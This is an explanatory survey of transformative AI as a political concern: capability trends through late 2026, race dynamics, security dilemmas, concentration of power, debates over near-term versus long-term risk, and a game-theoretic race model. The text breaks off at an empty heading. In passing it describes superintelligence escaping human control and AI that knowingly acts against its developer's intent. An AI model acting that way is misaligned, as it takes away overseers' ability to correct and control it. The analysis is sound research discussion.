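# Transformative AI as a long-term concern: international security, race dynamics and the concentration of power

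## Transformative AI and the three concerns it raises

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term refers to the size of the effect, not to a particular kind of machine. Some forecasters expect such AI within a few years, while other people expect it in decades, in centuries or never. Researchers who take the prospect seriously hope for large benefits in medicine, science and wealth, but they also have three political worries. AI this powerful might make war between major states more likely, push companies and governments into a race in which they neglect safety, or give a few people power that nobody else could check or take back.

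### What counts as transformative

Later writers tend to quote a definition from a blog post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a lot to judgement and therefore added a more specific test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that then drives a change of that size. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what people cost. Or it could drive the change directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

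Two related terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his 2014 book of that name, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Karnofsky thought that either would very probably be transformative, but that AI could be transformative without being either. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might greatly speed up technological progress even if it were very bad at running a restaurant.

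People also use "transformative" much more loosely, for example to describe banking software. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels, all involving change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated and well supplied. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to the paper's "radically transformative", so people using the same word can easily misunderstand each other.

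In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe deliberately chose a middle sense of the term: AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". This was partly because the early steps of a revolution can look small. Dafoe noted that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers have an idea, write code to try it, run an experiment on a lot of compute (processing power), read the results and decide what to try next. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does enough of this work for progress to feed on itself. A model takes over some of the coding and experiments, so the laboratory gets through more research each month, and its next model arrives sooner or is better than it would have been. The new model can take over more of the work, perhaps including some decisions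 that the old one got wrong, which speeds up research again. This process can be gradual, and people could stay in charge of it for a good while.

Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles depends on what else research needs. Dafoe uses a toy formula in which progress equals the smallest of several inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose research progress is limited by whichever of labour, compute and data is scarcest. If AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays fixed, progress rises only until compute becomes the limit. But if labour was the scarce input and there was compute and data to spare, the same increase makes progress jump. Real research is more flexible than this, because clever researchers can design experiments that need less compute. Still, a good part of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

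Faster AI research matters politically because it widens the gap in capability between a leading developer and its rivals. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rival and both follow the same path. At the ordinary pace of research, the leader is ahead by six months of progress. If AI doubles that pace, the same six months contain a year's worth of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace they contain five years' worth. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap between what the two systems can do at any given moment is much larger, and that gap is what would matter in a cyberattack or a war. The six-month delay could also grow if the leader kept its best models for its own research and the rival had to do without them.

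Faster progress makes a lead more valuable but no safer, because rivals can steal the technology. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that automates research, and maybe the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Where things stood in late 2026

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's original paper, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled humans on a large set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,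 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and its doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Even careful forecasters have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this guess already looked much too conservative.

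A 27-hour horizon means that a model fails about half of tasks of that length, not that it can work unsupervised for 27 hours. That failure rate would be unacceptable in most jobs. Some doublings of the horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. This makes the early growth in horizons less impressive, but it does less to discount the recent growth, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

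In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the work that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some of the company's researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for these agents. If laboratories come to buy research labour by the hour, money and compute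 will matter more in determining who leads.

The METR and OpenAI figures don't fit together very well. Models that manage 27-hour test tasks half the time fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that come up in real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at a stricter standard of 80% success and found that extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data did and 41 times as long as Google's did. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own everyday work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

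A likely reason is that developers train models most heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Choosing a research direction is among the hardest kinds of work to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still improving at this task, since METR now rates the newest ones as borderline and rated those of a year earlier as clearly inadequate.

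The most direct evidence on recursive self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the AI company Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing, which in terms of Dafoe's formula means that no other input had yet become the smallest.

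That would be a very important result, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR calls the uncertainty significant. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its individual measures suggest, and says that people at the company still set the priorities.

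### From a faster laboratory to a changed world

The main doubt about how soon AI could be transformative is that adoption takes time. Even if a laboratory works ten times faster, somebody still has to buy the new systems, build the machines that go with them, and reorganise offices, hospitals and armies around them. A defence ministry with a brilliant design for a drone, for example, still needs a budget, a factory and trained crews. History gives this doubt some support, as Britain's industrial revolution took about a century. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point to the "productivity paradox", in which a broadly useful technology raises productivity only after many complementary inventions have followed it. They note that many economists saw AI as going through such a phase.

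The doubt applies most to economic growth and military hardware. A tool for breaking into computer networks, or for reading everyone's messages, requires far less physical construction, and the people who want it may adopt it before AI spreads through the rest of the economy. AI could therefore upset the balance of power between states, or between a government and its citizens, well before it had a visible effect on economic growth.

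Forecasts of timing vary widely and refer to different events. At the short end, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for these dates, so its uncertainty carries over to them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, which is a reason both to take the news seriously and to avoid relying too heavily on the model.

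Older estimates were more spread out. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Dafoe cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave AI that beats all humans at all tasks about a 10% chance of arriving within a decade and 25% within two. The respondents disagreed enormously. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that many people thought radical transformation was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible. These estimates all predate the present generation of models, and they are better evidence of how long experts have disagreed than of what to expect now.

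### The three concerns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out much of the underlying reasoning. It has chapters on how fast an "intelligence explosion" might go, on whether the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others), and on what happens if several powerful AI projects exist side by side. Dafoe's 2018 agenda turned these themes into a research programme for students of politics. Among its risks are strategic instability, "reinforced totalitarianism" and "an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values", and those are the three concerns in brief. (Dafoe's list of possible catastrophes has four entries. In it the race appears as something that makes badly controlled AI more likely, and the fourth entry is a slow erosion of values, as competition keeps forcing everyone to trade what they care about for power and wealth.)

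Dafoe uses a scenario to show how the concerns connect. In it, a leading AI laboratory comes to believe that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in fields such as hacking, intelligence analysis, persuasion and perhaps AI research itself, and word of this gets out.

The concern about international security is that a rival state has to wonder whether it will be able to defend itself in two years' time, and whether it would do better to act while it still can. Dafoe lists sudden shifts in power and large advantages to striking first among the conditions that could tempt a great power into preventive war, and adds that AI could speed up a crisis until humans can no longer manage it. These dangers can arise even without an aggressor. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for cases where the steps one state takes to protect itself make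 others less safe, so that they respond in kind. One country builds up its army out of fear, its neighbour sees the bigger army and arms as well, and both end up poorer and more frightened. AI could make the dilemma worse because its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in another country's grid.

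Race dynamics arise because competing laboratories may each prefer to test their systems slowly but fear that a less careful rival will develop transformative AI first, so each takes more risk than it would alone. Some researchers call this a structural risk because it arises from everyone's incentives and doesn't require a malfunction or malicious intent. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe conjectured that making an AI system do what people intend might be fairly easy if developers can test the finished system at length, as drug companies test a new medicine, and almost impossible if they can't. If he is right, safety depends heavily on whether the leading developer can take the time to test. He also quoted the chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, who feared a "race to the finish" in which developers cut corners and thought the problem would be even harder to solve between national governments.

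Transformative AI could also concentrate power in whoever controls the laboratory that builds it. Even if the new systems are safe, in the sense that they do exactly what they are told, someone has to instruct them. That might be a chief executive, a president or a small group of officials, and they would have tools for surveillance, persuasion and force that no earlier ruler had. Dafoe's agenda warns that advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift control away from the public "towards elites and especially leaders", and could leave democracies open to takeover from within. Better engineering alone does not remove this concern, because a perfectly obedient AI system is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that sometimes refuses.

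## How these concerns differ from near-term harms

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or will soon cause, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Many researchers see war, racing and the concentration of power as a different kind of problem that calls for different experts and remedies. Some critics reply that AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary dangers. Others complain that talk about the distant future draws attention away from people AI is hurting today.

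These concerns are said to differ from near-term harms in five ways: where the harm comes from, what evidence there is for it, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, and who could fix it.

### A biased hiring tool under the five tests

A company that gets thousands of job applications a month might train a model to rank them, using its managers' past decisions as examples. If those managers mostly hired men, the model could learn to rank women lower. It could keep doing so even after the company deletes every applicant's sex from the data, because details such as the name of a women's college still reveal it.

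The source of this harm is one system and the company that runs it. Nobody intended the harm, and no competitor forced it on the company. A security dilemma is different, because two governments can bring on a war that neither wants even if each one's AI works perfectly. (Concentration of power fits this test less well. A coup has plotters, and stopping them would stop it.)

An auditor can easily test for the bias by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and measuring how far the rankings differ. Nobody can run such a test on a war that hasn't happened, so the evidence has to come from historical parallels, mathematical models and the behaviour of current systems. People disagreed about how much to do on such evidence long before AI. In his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's memories of 1939,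 when Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

The company can also undo much of what it did by switching the tool off, retraining it and compensating the women it turned away. The women won't get back the years they spent in worse jobs, but the courts, newspapers and regulators that correct such wrongs still exist. They might not survive a nuclear war, or a government that can identify its opponents before they organise. Either would also affect whole populations, perhaps including people who aren't born yet, rather than a few thousand applicants.

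A company can fix a biased algorithm on its own, and a court can order it to. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) consider efforts by single companies or countries appropriate for accidental algorithmic bias, but argue that many other significant risks, such as race dynamics, require people to change their behaviour together.

So the hiring tool falls at the near-term end of all five tests, but a small change in circumstances could move it toward the other end. If most large employers licensed the same model, it would rank the same woman low nearly everywhere she applied, millions of people would be in her position, and an employer that gave up the tool would pay more for recruitment than its rivals. The software would be the same, but the harm would reach much further, competition between employers would help sustain it, and no single employer could fix it.

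### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most discussions of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The hiring tool also belongs in this category. In misuse, a person uses a working system unethically, for example to fake a voice and defraud someone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of accident and misuse both focus on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies that apply at that step, such as more careful engineers, ethical guidelines and punishment for the guilty. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for cases where a technology changes everyone's surroundings and incentives. The test for structural risk is whether the danger would stay about the same if any one person or organisation behaved differently. They compared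 it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see whether a crisis would pass risked having its army still at home when the enemy's was at the border. On this interpretation, the railways helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how harm could arise without an accident or misuse.

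Incentives can also lead to accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

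Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. It describes structural risks as harms that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. DeepMind considers this a much bigger category than the others and thinks each risk in it may need its own approach. It also says that an AI developer is poorly placed to deal with these risks, since the remedy is often a new norm or institution. The company's safety strategy therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment (AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent). That is a reasonable choice for a company, but it leaves the biggest category mostly to people outside the laboratories.

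The categories overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, concedes that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. A more practical worry is that calling a risk "structural" excuses the people responsible. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

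Structural explanations need not have this effect. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) trace the 737 MAX crashes, the *Challenger* disaster and the Three Mile Island accident to shared organisational pressures, and argue that AI developers now face the same pressures. Their explanation is structural, but they still name the organisations that ought to change. Uber was also under real pressure, but someone there still switched off the brake.

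Structural risks can be near-term, although the phrase "structural risk" is sometimes mistakenly used as another name for long-term risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of structural risks includes monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy, all standard examples of near-term harm. Classifying harms by their source therefore distinguishes some present harms from others, but doesn't separate present harms from future ones.

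### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) examines how researchers have used the labels "near-term" and "long-term". It lists the effects of transformative AI on international security, race dynamics and power relations among the standard examples of long-term issues. It also shows that even a single author can define the two terms by different criteria. For instance, a careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise ("today") and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

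Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: whether the concern is with today's systems or much more advanced ones, whether the consequences are immediate or far in the future, how certain and well understood the problem is, and how extreme it would be. Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can score high on one and low on another. For example, a hiring tool needs no advanced capabilities, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have very long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. This could well happen if people who lose out on jobs also live in worse areas and send their children to worse schools.

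Some researchers think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" have caused pointless arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. The real disagreement was whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, was more direct about this when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

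Certainty and extremity correspond to two of the five tests, evidence and reach. Impacts come close to a third, since a harm that nobody can undo has long-lasting consequences. Capabilities have no counterpart among the tests, which is probably for the best, because this part of the distinction is out of date. When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, advanced AI seemed far off to most people. Some of the forecasters in the previous section now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, and if they are even roughly right, "long-term" concerns could arrive within one parliament's term.

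Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on all four questions. Someone who thinks the worst-off people alive today should be helped first may work on algorithmic injustice however large the other risks are, while someone who gives future generations equal weight may not.

The two groups can still work together. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that each would benefit from reading the other's work. Policies and collaborations set up now to address privacy or bias could shape what happens when AI is far more powerful, and people who work on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without having to agree on the reasons. For example, both groups might want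 outside auditors to inspect AI models, one to look for discrimination and the other to look for signs that the models can hack. Such agreements work only while both groups want the same measure, and sometimes they want different ones.

### Catastrophe from many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. If so, people who work on present problems may already be working on existential risk. Most writers on the subject imagine such a catastrophe as sudden, and the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a single decisive event. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the usual cause is a superintelligence that escapes human control. On Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's ability to recover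 until a further shock causes a permanent collapse.

In the decisive case, the damage starts with one system, which can reach nearly everything and becomes harder to stop with each gain. In the accumulative case, many different systems each damage one part of society, the damage spreads along particular connections, and problems that people could have managed separately make one another worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. Faked media have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer believe anything they read or hear won't cooperate with the authorities, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

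Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without taking humanity with them, but argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one place spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic supports the opposite view at least as well, because the world recovered. The hypothesis needs evidence that connected systems can fail beyond repair, and a story about 2040 can't provide that. Kasirzadeh does call for simulations to test the idea, and for monitoring to detect when accumulated damage is nearing a threshold.

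The hypothesis is useful even if extinction is the wrong end point, because it shows how a harm can pass the tests for reach and reversibility without superintelligence, and so why the two agendas might share a subject. It also changes the remedy. Kasirzadeh recommends central control on the model of nuclear non-proliferation for decisive risks, and a system modelled on financial regulation for accumulative ones, with many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings. A section below covers the related argument that people could gradually lose political influence as AI replaces their labour.

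### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a break with ordinary technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They expect its effects to take decades and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

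Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use. Because adoption is slow, as the previous section described, they think even a sudden advance in a laboratory would leave society time to adapt. American factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

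Narayanan and Kapoor treat races as an old problem with known solutions. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners neglected safety to compete, and stopped when regulators made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence in California and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Uber as evidence that competition causes accidents, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as evidence that the market punishes companies for them. Both are right, but the market's correction depended on people seeing whose car had crashed and on the industry surviving to learn from it. The larger concerns may not meet these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the correction failed for social media, where it is much harder to prove which company caused which harm.

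"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects less of the long-term concern than its title suggests. It leaves out military AI because that work is secret and has its own dynamics, so it doesn't address most of the concern about international security. It lists concentration of power as a serious risk, alongside entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. But it dismisses catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goal, or at least calls it "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025, for example, an asteroid seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of measurement will settle whether it happens, though whether AI makes it more likely is partly a question that research could settle.

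*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this settles whether AI is continuous with past technologies. That seems logically right, since gradual change can still lead to an unprecedented outcome. The essay also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about the labour market in 2035.

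The journalist Derek Thompson similarly accepted their economics but rejected their view of risk. In answer, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Its case on misuse rests instead on the claim that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do if governments invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It notes that software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years and became mainly a tool for defenders. But they don't expect defenders to benefit automatically, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

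An AI laboratory can also use a new model in its own research immediately. This weakens the claim that advances inside laboratories matter little until the rest of the economy adopts them, at least for hacking or surveillance.

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could prove them wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, arguing that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. This fits the prediction, but the professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg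 and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a weak test, because people often give to charity willingly.

The dispute matters for policy because the two views can call for opposite measures. Letting only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI makes sense if the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control. But if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, this policy would give the technology to the kind of small group that others ought to worry about. People with "long-term" concerns also disagree with one another about this, since some may want central control to prevent rogue AI, while others oppose it because they fear dictators.

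The word "normal" in the title "AI as Normal Technology" has misled some readers into thinking that no action is needed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that they should have stressed resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophic ones. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

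### Whether talk of distant risk distracts from present harm

In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers such critics, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some critics add that talk of doomsday is a distraction that suits technology companies, which would rather discuss imaginary machines than their actual products.

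Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, or five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

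The headlines about existential risk did raise concern about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such a risk rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction charge were right, the headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how ratings of immediate harms changed compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

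| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
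| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction that the critics predict. It falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way and allow a drop of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If reading these headlines does distract people, the effect is small.

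Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd if participants took the end of humanity literally, and may mean that some of them never really pictured it.

The experiments measured what people think after reading five headlines, whereas the charge that long-term risks distract from present harms is largely about money and political attention. People can worry about both at once, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time, so whatever they spend on superintelligence is not available for work on hiring tools. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about petitions and AI policies, but they had no data on grants or enacted laws. They also couldn't test the effects of years of coverage, or whether companies use distant risks to steer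 officials away from rules that would cost them money now. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Studying the effect on funding and legislation would require following grants, hearings and bills over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on distant ones grew.

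## A mathematical model of a race between AI developers

Race dynamics are said to make AI dangerous even when every developer would rather be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this claim into a small mathematical model, and economists and political scientists have been changing its assumptions ever since. The model is useful because it makes clear which assumptions produce the danger, and because some of its conclusions are surprising, especially that teams may be safer knowing less. It can't be used to estimate how dangerous a real race is.

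### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes an AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

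A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because e also depends on how bad the disaster would be. The value of e is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured relative to winning. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.1, however much it hates its rival.

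The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this seldom makes up for a difference in skill, but if μ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each team, such that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Teams might reach it gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

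### Teams that know nothing

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew how much money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

All the teams face the same decision, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than ε. With more teams, there are more rivals to overtake, but overtaking any one of them is less likely to decide the race, and the two effects cancel. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/μ.

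The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% risk. If enmity falls to e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

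When both teams choose s = 0.5, neither can gain by changing its safety level alone. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an average payoff of 0.25. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time, but its average payoff would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win 40.5% of the time and get 0.243. If both teams chose complete safety, each would get 0.5, twice as much as in equilibrium, but this outcome would be unstable. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would get about 0.536, and its rival would then have a reason to lower its safety too.

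### Teams that can see each other

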